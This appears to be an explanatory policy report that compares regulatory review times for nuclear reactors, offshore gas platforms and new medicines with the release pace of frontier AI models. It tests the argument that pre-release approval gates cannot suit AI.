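# How long safety regulators take to review, and how often frontier AI models are released

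## The comparison and the argument built on it

In several hazardous industries, a regulator must examine the evidence and give permission before a company can act, for example to build a nuclear reactor in the United States, run a gas platform off Australia or sell a new medicine in the European Union. Frontier models are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest capability reached at the time, and their developers have mostly decided for themselves when to release them. Proposals to require permission before release usually follow the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A frequent objection is that regulators take years, while AI developers release new models every few weeks or months.

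The idea of an "FDA for AI" dates back to at least 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, proposed it to Congress, as Carpenter (2024) recounts in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. *Certified Safe* (2024) developed the idea into a full scheme and listed steps that governments should pursue before applying it to frontier models. In 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release. Castro (2026) reported the remark and argued against the proposal in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, also called for an FDA-style approval system, according to Shibu (2026) in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

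### What a gate is

A gate is a point at which an activity or release may not go ahead until a regulator has given permission. *Permissioning and licensing*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a regime in which certain work can start or continue only when the regulator gives its consent, grants a licence or accepts a safety case. *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses the term "hold point" for a stage in a project that the operator must not go past until the regulator releases it.

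The FDA must approve a new drug before it can be sold, but it oversees some other products without requiring approval. A manufacturer of infant formula must send the FDA a submission at least 90 days before sales begin, and the agency can object after reviewing it but does not approve the product. Many dietary supplements go on sale without any notice to the FDA, which inspects factories, monitors reports of harm, and acts afterwards if it finds a problem. A company that considers a food ingredient "generally recognized as safe" can choose whether to notify the FDA of that conclusion. Voluntary testing of AI models by a government laboratory is much like this last arrangement, because a developer can decline the test and can release the model whatever the testers find.

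The US government has a laboratory of this kind, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its latest name, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The laboratory works through voluntary agreements with developers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objects that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

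Critics on the other side doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, two models from the developer Anthropic. Anthropic saw no way to enforce the order short of shutting both down, and the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The Cato Institute calls the result a licensing system in disguise. *What Should Be Done*, an essay from the same weeks, makes the same charge and adds that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. Fable was already public when the government stopped it, whereas the limit on GPT-5.6 came before general release. That made the GPT-5.6 limit much more like a pre-release approval system, though without published requirements that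 a company could try to meet.

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, adds compulsory experiments to the definition. Under what he calls approval regulation, the regulator has a veto, and the firm must test its product to produce the data on which the regulator decides. This excludes systems that require only a fee or a form before a product may enter the market, as many governments do. He also attributes the main cost of approval regulation to the experiments rather than the agency's decision. A comparison of durations therefore has to separate the years a company spends producing evidence from the months a regulator spends reading it.

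### Three permissions and a release

A nuclear licence allows a company to build or run a reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues a "combined licence", which allows a company to build a power plant at one site and, under specified conditions, to operate it.

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a facility or system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. An offshore safety case is a document that Australia's regulator, NOPSEMA, expects to identify the hazards, assess the risks and set out the measures and management system that will control them. According to NOPSEMA's *Safety cases and validation*, nobody may construct, operate, modify or decommission a facility without an accepted safety case in force for that stage of its life.

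To get a drug approved in the United States, a company submits an application with evidence from its laboratory, animal and human tests. The FDA evaluates this evidence and must find that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use, according to *FDA Drug Approval* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress.

A developer releases a frontier model when it gives people outside the company access to it. It can offer the model through an app or a paid API that other companies' software can use, or publish the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) for anyone to download. Release may come in steps. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* describes an emerging norm of an evaluation period followed by staggered access for trusted institutions.

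### The parts of a review

A review's elapsed time is the calendar time between the event that starts the count and the event that ends it. Both events must be specified, because a typical review has several that could count as the start and several that could count as the end.

Work usually begins before there is an application. ONR inspectors meet the operator beforehand to understand the proposed activity, its main hazards and the evidence to expect, although ONR warns in its guidance that too much of this can damage its independence. NOPSEMA will not accept a safety case for assessment for a proposed facility until it has agreed with the operator on the scope of the facility's validation. Published review times usually leave out this earlier work, even though it affects them. The NRC tells applicants that thorough preparation can help its staff set a schedule several months shorter. Part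 of that saving may simply be work done before the application instead of during the review.

The NRC then does an acceptance review to check that the application is complete enough to examine. NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the Combined License Application for Nine Mile Point* records that the application for a proposed third reactor there arrived on 30 September 2008 and that the NRC finished its acceptance review on 12 December. After those 73 days, the substantive review had not started.

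During the main assessment, elapsed time includes both regulator time, when the regulator has the file, and the time the applicant spends answering questions. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) counts the two separately. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the assessment can take up to 210 "active" days, and the clock stops while the company prepares its answers, so the whole process usually lasts about a year. In 2022 the stops took longer on average than the assessment did, Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* reported, citing the agency.

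The end point is equally hard to define, because the experts' verdict and the formal decision are separate events. The NRC's published milestone for a new reactor licence is 18 months from the end of the acceptance review to the final safety evaluation. A presidential order of May 2025 also sets 18 months, but for a longer stretch of work, from the first required step to the final decision on the application. The FDA can end its first review of a drug with a letter listing deficiencies, after which the company may resubmit and begin another cycle. GAO's main figures cover only the first cycle and leave out companies that withdrew before it ended.

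An invented case shows how far apart honest answers can lie.

| Months | What happens | Who has the file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Pre-application meetings | No formal file yet |
| 8 to 10 | Submission and acceptance review | Regulator |
| 10 to 16 | First assessment, ending in questions | Regulator |
| 16 to 21 | Answers to the questions | Applicant |
| 21 to 25 | Second assessment and final evaluation | Regulator |
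| 25 to 27 | Formal decision | Regulator |

The company's director counts from the first meeting and reports that the review took 27 months. Counting from submission to decision gives 19 months, and the regulator reports 14, the time it had the file. All three figures are correct, so anyone arguing that regulators are slow can choose among them.

None of these figures measures how many hours reviewers spend on an application. Suppose the invented 14-month review took 4,200 hours of work. At 150 working hours a month, two reviewers would need the full 14 months, and seven could in principle finish in four. In practice, adding reviewers won't speed up every step, because an advisory committee meets on its own schedule and reviewers can't check an answer before the applicant sends it. Still, the NRC says that its schedule for a particular application depends partly on available staff, so a review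 may be long because it is thorough or because the application is waiting for staff.

### The mismatch argument

Castro gives the clearest short version of the argument about time. He writes that model development cycles often last months, while federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts 10 to 15 years for a drug with 10 to 15 months for the life of an AI model. The drug figure, from the US National Academies, runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of laboratory work and clinical trials and is not a review time. Castro does not say what start and end points his aircraft figure uses.

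Both pieces also object to gates on other grounds. They fear political interference or an advantage for large companies, and they see a conflict with free speech. Those objections would stand or fall in the same way if a review took an afternoon. The argument from time, laid out in steps, is this:

1. Gates in hazardous industries take many months or years.
2. Developers release frontier models every few weeks or months.
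3. A gate for AI would take about as long as the gates in those industries.
4. A gate slower than the release interval blocks releases or judges outdated models, and a gate made fast enough to avoid this stops being a real check.

Conclusion: permission gates do not suit AI.

The first premise holds only if the durations cover the reviews themselves, measured between stated events, and exclude the construction or clinical trials around them. The durations must also come from the right type of permission, because regulators review changes to existing plants as well as new plants, and the periods differ. NOPSEMA, for example, has 90 days to respond to a new safety case and 30 for a revised one. The comparison therefore requires a judgement about whether a new AI model is more like a new platform or an altered one.

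The second premise depends on how releases are counted. Pooling all developers makes the interval between releases look far shorter than it is for any single company. The interval also depends on whether the count includes cheaper variants of existing models, or wider access to models that selected customers already have. The relevant interval for the argument is the one between releases that the gate would cover.

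The third premise is a prediction, and opponents of gates often take it for granted. The Washington Examiner editorial *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* moves directly from medicines that the FDA has held back to AI applications that a similar veto would hold back. The prediction will come true only if whatever makes existing reviews long, such as repeated rounds of questions or too few qualified staff, recurs with AI. In Carpenter's analysis, drug review relies on an identifiable product, a known producer, and a manageable list of possible harms with probabilities attached, and he thinks frontier AI fits these conditions badly. If he is right, drug review times are a weak guide to AI review times, which might as easily be longer as shorter.

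The fourth premise contains two separate claims. The one about slow gates holds only if reviews cannot overlap with each other or with the developer's own work, or if delay alone is harmful. If a regulator took six months over each model but could examine three at once, a developer could still release a model every two months, each six months late. Mint's article supports the idea that delay alone is harmful, arguing that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and the eventual release would bring a sudden jump in capability.

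The claim is that a fast review becomes a rubber stamp, whose outcome would have been the same even if the evidence had been bad. This is true only if elapsed time itself makes a review rigorous, so that extra reviewers and earlier preparation could not make up for having less time.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only for someone who thinks delay does more harm than it prevents, as Castro clearly does. The AI Now Institute, which argues for approval before release, counts greater "regulatory friction" as one advantage of the FDA model, because it would make companies vet their systems before releasing them to the public.

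## How long nuclear licence reviews take

TerraPower, a US reactor developer, received permission to build a plant in Wyoming 23 months after it applied. Dominion Virginia Power waited nine and a half years for a licence to build and run a reactor in Virginia. Both applications went through broadly the same steps, of which the safety review usually takes up most of the time.

### The steps of a US review

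A company can apply for a construction permit for a reactor first and an operating licence later, or it can seek a combined licence for both. A reactor vendor can also ask the NRC to certify a design independently of any site. The certificate lasts 15 years, and the NRC does not reopen settled design questions when a company applies for a combined licence to build that design. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Application Reviews*, a staff study last updated in 2016, describes how a certification review proceeds.

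The NRC first decides whether to accept an application for review. In 2007 it extended this acceptance review from 30 to 60 days so that staff could judge an application's technical content as well as its completeness. It later required applications to contain enough information for staff to conduct a review, rather than just enough to begin one. Under this stricter standard, it declined to accept the first application for the APR1400, a Korean reactor design, in December 2013. The Korean companies applied again a year later and received their certificate in September 2019, 57 months after the second application and 69 months after the first.

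The safety review has six phases. Staff write a preliminary evaluation and send the applicant requests for additional information, then write a fuller evaluation that lists the issues still open. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, reviews this fuller evaluation. Staff resolve the open issues, the committee reviews the evaluation again, and staff issue the final version. The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* shows when each phase ended for a small reactor designed by NuScale. The NRC accepted NuScale's application on 23 March 2017.

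| Phase of the NuScale safety review | Ended | Months taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary evaluation and questions | 16 April 2018 | 12.8 |
| 2 and 3. Evaluation with open issues, and the committee's review of it | 12 July 2019 | 14.9 |
| 4. Evaluation with no open issues | 12 December 2019 | 5.0 |
| 5. Committee's second review | 31 July 2020 | 7.6 |
| 6. Final safety evaluation | 28 August 2020 | 0.9 |

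About 28 of the 41 months passed before the staff had a version with only a list of open issues left to settle. NuScale used some of that time to answer the NRC's questions. The NRC proposed a limit of 30 days for each answer, and NuScale asked for 60. It met the 60-day limit for about 70% of the questions on its application, according to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). The committee's first review ended on the same day as the staff's second phase, so it added little or no delay. A late design change by NuScale delayed the end of the committee's second review by more than five weeks.

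An application for a permit or licence goes through an environmental review and a safety review at the same time. Shortening the environmental review brings the decision forward only if that review would otherwise finish last. Since May 2026, applicants have been able to rely on generic findings for up to 100 of 119 environmental issues, according to the National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026). This would not have given TerraPower its permit sooner, because its environmental review finished before its safety review.

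After the staff's technical work, the NRC certifies a design by making a rule, which requires public comment and has its own timetable. A new reactor licence requires a hearing instead. In this mandatory hearing, which takes place even if nobody objects, the commissioners who head the NRC decide whether the staff's work supports the legally required findings. Opponents can also seek a contested hearing before a licensing board. In 2009 the NRC told applicants to expect 60 days for acceptance, 30 months for the detailed review if they used a certified design, and 12 months for the hearing, or about 44 months in all.

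### Completed reviews

The dates in the next table come from the NRC's staff study and schedule pages and its *New Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Applications*, a list current to September 2024. Each duration starts when the applicant submitted its application.

| Review | Submitted | End point | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000 design certification | 28 March 2002 | Certified, 27 January 2006 | 46 |
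| AP1000 amendment | May 2007 | Final rule, 30 December 2011 | 55 |
| ESBWR design certification | August 2005 | Certified, September 2014 | 109 |
| NuScale design | 6 January 2017 | Final safety evaluation, 28 August 2020 | 44 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, combined licence | 28 March 2008 | Issued, 10 February 2012 | 46 |
| Fermi 3, combined licence | 18 September 2008 | Issued, 1 May 2015 | 79 |
| North Anna 3, combined licence | 27 November 2007 | Issued, 2 June 2017 | 114 |

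NuScale's figure excludes the rulemaking that followed the safety evaluation, so its review looks shorter compared with those of the other designs than it really was. For the AP1000, a large Westinghouse reactor, the safety review took 27 months and the rulemaking took 19.

Westinghouse told the NRC that it planned an amendment at about the time it received the original certificate, and the amendment took nine months longer than the certification had. Construction of the first AP1000s in China was already leading to design changes, while NRC staff were reviewing several applications to build the same reactor in the United States. The NRC issued the Vogtle licence, for two AP1000s in Georgia, six weeks after it published the amended rule. The process took 46 months counting only the Vogtle licence application, or almost ten years counting from the day Westinghouse submitted the design.

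The table also leaves out applicants who gave up. The NRC's list includes at least six combined licence applications that companies withdrew or suspended. Other companies obtained a licence but did not use it. Duke Energy waited nine years for permission to build two reactors at its Lee site in South Carolina, received it in December 2016 and announced nine months later that it was cancelling them. A company with doubts about building has less reason to answer the regulator's questions quickly, so the electricity market, as well as the regulator, may have contributed to some of the longest durations.

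### Why some reviews ran long

General Electric-Hitachi's ESBWR took more than twice as long to certify as the original AP1000, and most of the usual causes of delay contributed. The NRC rewrote the relevant regulation and its guidance mid-review, and moved the work to a new office with different reviewers. Staff sent so many questions in a short period that the company struggled to answer them and staff struggled to read the answers. The company then changed the design to suit utilities considering buying it, so staff had to review some parts again. In late 2011, experience at operating plants raised a new question about the steam dryer. The NRC did not issue the certificate until 2014.

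AREVA, a French vendor, applied to the NRC in December 2007 for certification of its EPR. More than seven years later, it asked the NRC to suspend the review. AREVA had often answered late or incompletely, and it kept revising chapters that staff had already reviewed. The hardest dispute to resolve concerned the digital control system, which NRC staff considered too complex for AREVA to show that its safety functions were independent of one another. Regulators in several other countries also consistently raised concerns about the independence of the EPR's systems, which suggests that the delay was not just a result of the NRC being unusually strict.

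The NRC and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries shared the blame more evenly for delays in reviewing Mitsubishi's US-APWR reactor design. The NRC had not budgeted for the review and had too few reviewers when it began. Mitsubishi later changed its method of earthquake analysis, and then slowed the project to concentrate on restarting Japanese reactors after the Fukushima accident.

Delays in reviewing a reactor design also delay the licence applications that use it. The NRC attributes the long safety reviews for the Vogtle and Fermi combined licences mainly to waiting for their designs to be certified. The South Texas combined licence took 101 months for other reasons, including a change of vendor and questions about foreign ownership.

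Regulators take longer to learn a new technology, but this explains only part of the variation in review times. The AP600, one of the first US designs with passive safety systems, took 90 months from submission to certification. Its successor, the AP1000, took about half as long, partly because the NRC assigned some of the same reviewers and could reuse many of its earlier conclusions. But NuScale's design had several features that no reactor had used before, and staff still finished the review within the planned 42 months.

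They did so even though NuScale had not finished its piping design or its tests on a valve in the emergency cooling system when it applied. Testing during the review led to many changes in that valve system and many extra hours of work for both NuScale and the NRC. The NRC tracked 29 especially difficult issues, some of which arose because the design or its supporting evidence was incomplete.

Industry gives far more weight to the regulator's own habits. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) argues that NRC staff asked for more detail than they needed to make a safety finding and reopened matters the agency had already approved. The institute, a trade association, uses review fees as its main measure of staff effort. In 2017 dollars, the fees rose from $24 million for System 80+, a design certified in 1997,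 to $95 million for the US-APWR, which was still under review. NuScale expected to pay $55 million to $65 million for its review and rulemaking, although the NRC had originally forecast $40 million and the design had a third as many safety systems as a large reactor.

Those fees allow a rough estimate of reviewer effort. At an assumed $300 an hour, $60 million pays for 200,000 hours of work, which would take about 32 people 42 months if each worked 1,800 hours a year. The real number depends on the actual hourly charge and on how much went to contractors, but a large team was clearly at work, and most of the 42 months was not spent waiting in a queue.

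NRC staff concede in their report on NuScale that most reviews since the 1990s had run late or taken a great deal of effort, and that reviewers did not always know how much the system they were examining mattered to the plant's overall risk. However, they rejected NuScale's request for a formal appeal process because applicants could already take disagreements to senior managers or the commissioners. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the nuclear operator Constellation, complained in 2025 that companies were answering "silly questions", as reported in NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

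The NRC and licence applicants both have an interest in who is blamed for delays. Rising fees do not show which side is responsible, because fees go up both when staff ask unnecessary questions and when an applicant changes its design partway through the review. The NRC warned in a 2016 study that its published durations include delays from both sides, and its staff proposed to report them separately in future. For example, if an applicant asked for a one-year pause in a 42-month review, the agency would report 42 months of NRC review and 54 months in total.

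### TerraPower's permit for Kemmerer

Kemmerer Unit 1 is a 345-megawatt reactor cooled by liquid sodium. It was the first commercial reactor the NRC had approved for construction in nearly a decade, and the first not cooled by ordinary water in more than 40 years.

Before the official review period began, TerraPower held more than 60 meetings with the NRC, according to *Advanced Reactor Landscape* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation by the company's head of regulatory affairs. It also prepared 15 topical reports, each on a specific technical subject, which became part of the application. *Full Speed Ahead* (Madison, 2026) reports that TerraPower spent more than a million staff hours on the application itself. At 1,800 hours a year, that is over 550 person-years, several times the rough estimate for the NRC's whole review of NuScale.

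TerraPower submitted its application for Kemmerer 1 on 28 March 2024, and the NRC sent its acceptance letter on 21 May. Power Magazine's *TerraPower's Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* (2026) dates the acceptance a week earlier and describes the first schedule, a 27-month review with the final safety evaluation due in August 2026. Staff completed a draft evaluation in February 2025, a month early, and moved the target for the final one up to June 2026. In July 2025, after a presidential order had called for faster reviews, the NRC shortened the schedule again.

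The final environmental statement followed in October 2025. The advisory committee, which had concentrated on the new and unusual safety features, reported to the commissioners on 16 November. The NRC announced on 1 December that it had completed the safety evaluation (NRC, 2025). The commissioners authorised the permit on 4 March 2026 (NRC, 2026). TerraPower's chief executive said his team had by then worked with NRC staff for more than four years.

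| Start of the count | Months to the safety evaluation | Months to authorisation of the permit |
|---|---|---|
| First work with NRC staff | Not stated | More than 48 |
| Submission, 28 March 2024 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Acceptance letter, 21 May 2024 | 18.3 | 21.4 |

The NRC reports that it finished the safety review in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) gives a figure of five months ahead, and says the agency missed its revised goal of a decision by the end of 2025. The figures differ because the NRC counted to the safety evaluation, while Nuclear News counted to the permit.

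The presidential order can explain only part of the time saved, because staff had finished their draft and cut two months from the schedule before President Trump signed the order in May 2025. Most of the time was saved afterwards, when the NRC moved the final evaluation from June 2026 to December 2025. Jeremy Bowen, a senior NRC official, credited the applicant's cooperation and said the biggest challenge was training staff in a technology new to them.

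TerraPower still needs an operating licence to run the plant. It started construction in April 2026 and aims to apply for the licence by March 2028. That second review will cover the detailed behaviour of the plant's systems, what operators should do when something goes wrong, and security and emergency planning. If acceptance takes two months and the safety evaluation 18, the evaluation will be ready around November 2029, more than five and a half years after the first application. Construction will fill much of the gap between the two reviews, so the regulator will not be reviewing for the whole period, but the 23 months of the first review are only part of the time it takes to license a reactor.

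TerraPower has also taken the design to Britain, where ONR and the Environment Agency examine reactor designs through the Generic Design Assessment. The company sent a preliminary inquiry in April 2025 and a formal submission in October. The regulators accepted the design into the first stage in February 2026, ten months after the inquiry.

### The move to 18 months

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 (NEIMA) required the NRC to publish a milestone schedule for each type of application and to report when it missed a milestone. The NRC originally allowed up to 42 months from the end of the acceptance review to the final safety evaluation. Much shorter periods took effect on 23 May 2025, the day of the presidential order.

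| Type of review | Earlier milestone (months) | Since May 2025 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Design certification, water-cooled reactor | 42 | 18 |
| Construction permit | 36 | 18 |
| Combined licence using a certified design | 30 | 18 |
| Early approval of a site | 24 | 18 |
| Renewal of a water-cooled reactor's operating licence | 18 | 12 |

Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to replace its non-binding milestones with fixed deadlines. The 18-month deadline for an application to build and operate a reactor must cover the steps before and after the safety evaluation as well as the evaluation itself. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Makeover*, a summary of the order, the NRC should pause the deadline only if the applicant fails to do its part.

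Kemmerer would have missed such a deadline even though its staff review was among the NRC's fastest. The NRC took 54 days to accept the application, and another 93 days passed between the announcement of the safety evaluation and the commissioners' authorisation, which covered only construction. To meet the deadline with those two periods unchanged, staff would have had to finish the safety evaluation in about 13 months instead of 18.

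The NRC has not yet set the binding deadlines, but says it will do so in a future rulemaking. In the meantime, it has capped the fees it can charge for a safety evaluation, and in August 2026 it issued staff instructions that include examples of what may count as failure by the applicant. Pillsbury's *NRC Proposed Rule Seeks to Streamline and Accelerate Adjudicatory Proceedings* (2026) contrasts the order's 18-month limit with the 25-month limit that Congress set for some reactor applications in the ADVANCE Act of 2024.

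The NRC is behind schedule in revising its regulations. Executive Order 14300 gave it 18 months to finish, until November 2026. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), current to 1 September, lists 2027 dates for 15 of the planned final rules. None of the 15 has decision deadlines in its title, but a broad rule on reactor licensing, due in February 2027, could contain them.

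The NRC published a final rule on contested hearings on 3 November 2026, and it will apply to proceedings announced from 3 December, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Hearings on the most complex applications should finish within 18 months, those on simpler ones within 12, and those on the simplest within six. Hearings will also start soon after the licensing board admits an objection, without waiting for staff to complete their technical review. The NRC's general counsel expects hearings to end no later than that review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

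How much time this will save is uncertain, because the NRC has given differing accounts of past hearings. When it proposed the rule, the NRC said that hearings had run well beyond 12 to 18 months. Its 2016 study found that hearings for the combined licences issued by then, including those for Vogtle, Fermi and South Texas, had stayed within the 12 months allowed. The two accounts may both be true, because the first covers many types of application and the second only a handful of new plants. For new reactors, though, the earlier record suggests that the safety review caused more delay than the hearings.

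The NRC has also narrowed the work that goes into a decision. In November 2026 it finalised a rule that changes the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026). In NuScale's case, the committee's second review took over seven months. At Kemmerer, the committee reported two weeks before staff announced the completed evaluation, so reducing its role would have saved much less time there.

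The NRC is losing reviewers. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff departures and a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts in the 2027 budget. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most experienced people were leaving and that those who remained might eventually have more work than they could do. Kemmerer's reviewers needed time to learn an unfamiliar technology even though the applicant was well prepared. Newer staff would have more to learn, and half as long to review a construction permit as the NRC allowed before May 2025.

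## Offshore safety cases and drug applications, reviewed on a fixed clock

NOPSEMA and the FDA both work to a review clock, a period fixed by law, rule or agreement within which the regulator should decide. NOPSEMA has 90 days to respond to a new offshore safety case, and the FDA aims to act on most new drugs within about a year. By comparison, reviews of new reactors in the United States have taken from under two years to more than nine.

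### Four properties of a review clock

An applicant who hears that a regulator has 90 days needs to know four more things. The first is what starts the clock, which may be the arrival of the application or a later check that it is complete. The second is what pauses or extends the clock, such as a round of questions. The third is what the regulator must do to meet the deadline, since sending a list of defects or a letter asking for more time may be enough. The fourth is the default at expiry, meaning what happens if the time runs out without a decision.

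If the time limit passes without a decision, the rules provide for one of three outcomes. Under deemed permission, the applicant may go ahead. For example, a US company may begin testing an experimental drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its plans, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Under deemed refusal, the application is treated as rejected, and the applicant may be able to appeal. Often, though, the expiry has no legal effect, so the review continues and the applicant still lacks permission.

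Who is affected by a slow regulator depends on what happens when the review deadline passes. Under deemed permission, applications are then approved automatically, so an agency with too few staff lets them through without reading them properly and the public bears the risk. Where a missed deadline has no effect, the applicant has to wait until the agency finishes its review.

When the clock starts and whether it stops can matter more than the number of days. Suppose two regulators both advertise 90-day reviews. Each takes 20 days to check that an application is complete, then asks questions that the company takes 45 days to answer. If the first regulator's clock starts on arrival and never stops, the company gets a decision by day 90. If the second regulator's clock starts after the check and stops while the company answers, the decision could come as late as day 155 and still be on time.

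### A new safety case in Australia

The Australian Government's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024) set the time limits for NOPSEMA's reviews. They took effect on 12 June 2025 and largely restate rules from 2009, according to the Australian Government's *Replacement Explanatory Statement*.

Before the clock starts, an operator must register with NOPSEMA and usually agree with it on what an independent validator will check. NOPSEMA can require a validator's statement for any new facility or significant change. For a new facility, the validator reports on whether the design, construction and installation include measures that protect the people on board.

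The controls in the safety case must reduce the risk of major accidents to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The case must also include analyses of fire, explosion and evacuation, and the operator must show that it consulted the workforce while writing the case.

By law, the 90 days start when NOPSEMA receives the case. Staff first do what NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) calls a pre-assessment. They check that a registered operator sent the case, that it is clear which regulation applies, and that NOPSEMA and the operator have agreed the scope of any validation. This test is much lighter than the NRC's acceptance review, which also covers technical content. If a submission fails, NOPSEMA may return it or delay the start of the assessment.

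Within the 90 days, NOPSEMA must tell the operator that it has accepted the case, rejected it, accepted it for only some stages of the facility's life, or accepted it with conditions. If it can't decide in time, it can instead say so in writing and propose a timetable, for which the regulations set no maximum length.

The 90 days keep running while NOPSEMA waits for the operator to answer a written request for information, and it must allow at least 30 days for each answer. If it asks on day 40 and the answer arrives on day 70, it has 20 days left to read the answer and decide. Two rounds of questions can take up 60 of the 90 days, although assessors can work on other parts of the case while they wait.

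If NOPSEMA sends nothing by day 90, the operator does not gain permission, and a late decision is still valid. Anyone who carries out an activity at an offshore facility without a safety case in force for that facility commits an offence. According to the Australian Government's statement, an operator that disagrees with a rejection cannot have the merits of the decision independently reviewed. It can go to court, but only on grounds such as unfair procedure or an error of law.

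The safety case requirement applies at the offshore site. NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025) explains that a company doesn't need a safety case to build a platform in a shipyard, even in Australia. For a facility under construction elsewhere, the operator can submit the case before agreeing the scope of validation. Much of the assessment can therefore take place during construction, and a 90-day review need not add 90 days to the project. The operator risks paying to build something that NOPSEMA later rejects.

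### Fitting the work into 90 days

NOPSEMA assesses a few requirements in detail in every safety case, including the identification of major accident hazards and consultation with the workforce, and samples the rest. In a new case, assessors normally choose at least three topics to examine closely, and wherever possible two of these are specific major accidents. When choosing, they consider the level of risk, the uncertainty and any novel technology.

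They also start by assuming that the operator's information is correct. A false statement in a part of the case that nobody sampled could go unnoticed unless the validator caught it or an inspector found it later. NOPSEMA inspects facilities after acceptance, and carried out 83 health and safety inspections in 2025.

The limit on questions saves the most time. NOPSEMA normally allows itself two requests for further information on a new case. If the case still falls short, NOPSEMA takes this as a sign of poor quality and prefers to reject the case rather than make a third request. For the same reason, assessors may attach conditions only in exceptional circumstances and with the chief executive's agreement.

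The NRC, by contrast, accepted NuScale's application with parts of the design unfinished and worked through the gaps during a 41-month review. NOPSEMA's policy requires the operator to finish that kind of work before submitting or between submissions. The two agencies' published review times therefore cover different amounts of work, in addition to the difference between a reactor and a gas platform.

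### When the first answer is no

Before NOPSEMA can reject a safety case, it must give the operator a reasonable opportunity to change and resubmit it. Its policy allows up to 180 days for this. Resubmission starts a new 90-day review period.

An operator might therefore submit a case on day 0 and hear on day 90 that NOPSEMA proposes to reject it. If the operator takes the full 180 days to rewrite the case, it resubmits on day 270 and may receive acceptance on day 360, almost a year after it first submitted. NOPSEMA would have met its 90-day deadline both times and had the file for 180 of the 360 days. If the second version also fails, NOPSEMA must reject it, but the operator may make a new submission.

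Waiting for the operator's validator can add a further delay. NOPSEMA tells operators that it must receive any required validation before the assessment period ends in order to accept the case. Its policy allows more time, stating that NOPSEMA will ordinarily reject the case if a satisfactory validation statement has not arrived within 60 days of finishing the assessment.

### Changes to a facility already in use

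NOPSEMA has 30 days to respond to a revised safety case, though it can again reply that it needs longer. It normally makes only one request for information, and must allow at least ten days for an answer to each request. If it rejects the revision, the previous case stays in force, so the operator can usually carry on as before but cannot make the change. But a rejection can lead NOPSEMA to reconsider the existing case, and it can withdraw its acceptance of that case after giving 30 days' notice.

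Assessors can review revisions faster because they focus on the reason for the revision and usually don't reassess the rest of the case. Many changes never reach assessors because, according to NOPSEMA, operators can handle less significant ones through their own internal procedures.

The regulations list the changes that do require a revision. They include:

- a modification that the existing case does not adequately cover
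- a series of modifications that together would significantly change the risk of a major accident
- the loss or removal of a control critical to safety, with a few exceptions
- technical knowledge that has gone out of date, so that the case no longer covers what it should

The operator must also submit a revision every five years, even if it made other revisions in between. The rule on series of modifications prevents an operator from avoiding review by splitting a large change into small ones.

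NOPSEMA will not assess two submissions for the same safety case at once, presumably because each revision builds on the text of the one before. If an operator sends a revision while an earlier submission is awaiting a decision, NOPSEMA replies that it cannot yet decide on the later one and, if possible, proposes a timetable. An operator that wanted to make a significant change every two weeks would have to combine its changes or wait for a decision on each one before the next could be assessed. The rule prevents parallel reviews, which are one way to combine slow reviews with frequent releases.

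### Comments on the design

Since June 2025, anyone planning to build an offshore production or greenhouse gas storage facility, or to convert an existing vessel to such a use, has also had to send NOPSEMA a design notification. The notification describes the chosen design, the alternatives considered and the reasons for the choice. It must arrive before construction begins and early enough for NOPSEMA's comments to influence the final design. NOPSEMA suggests that companies send it after choosing a concept but before doing much of the detailed engineering.

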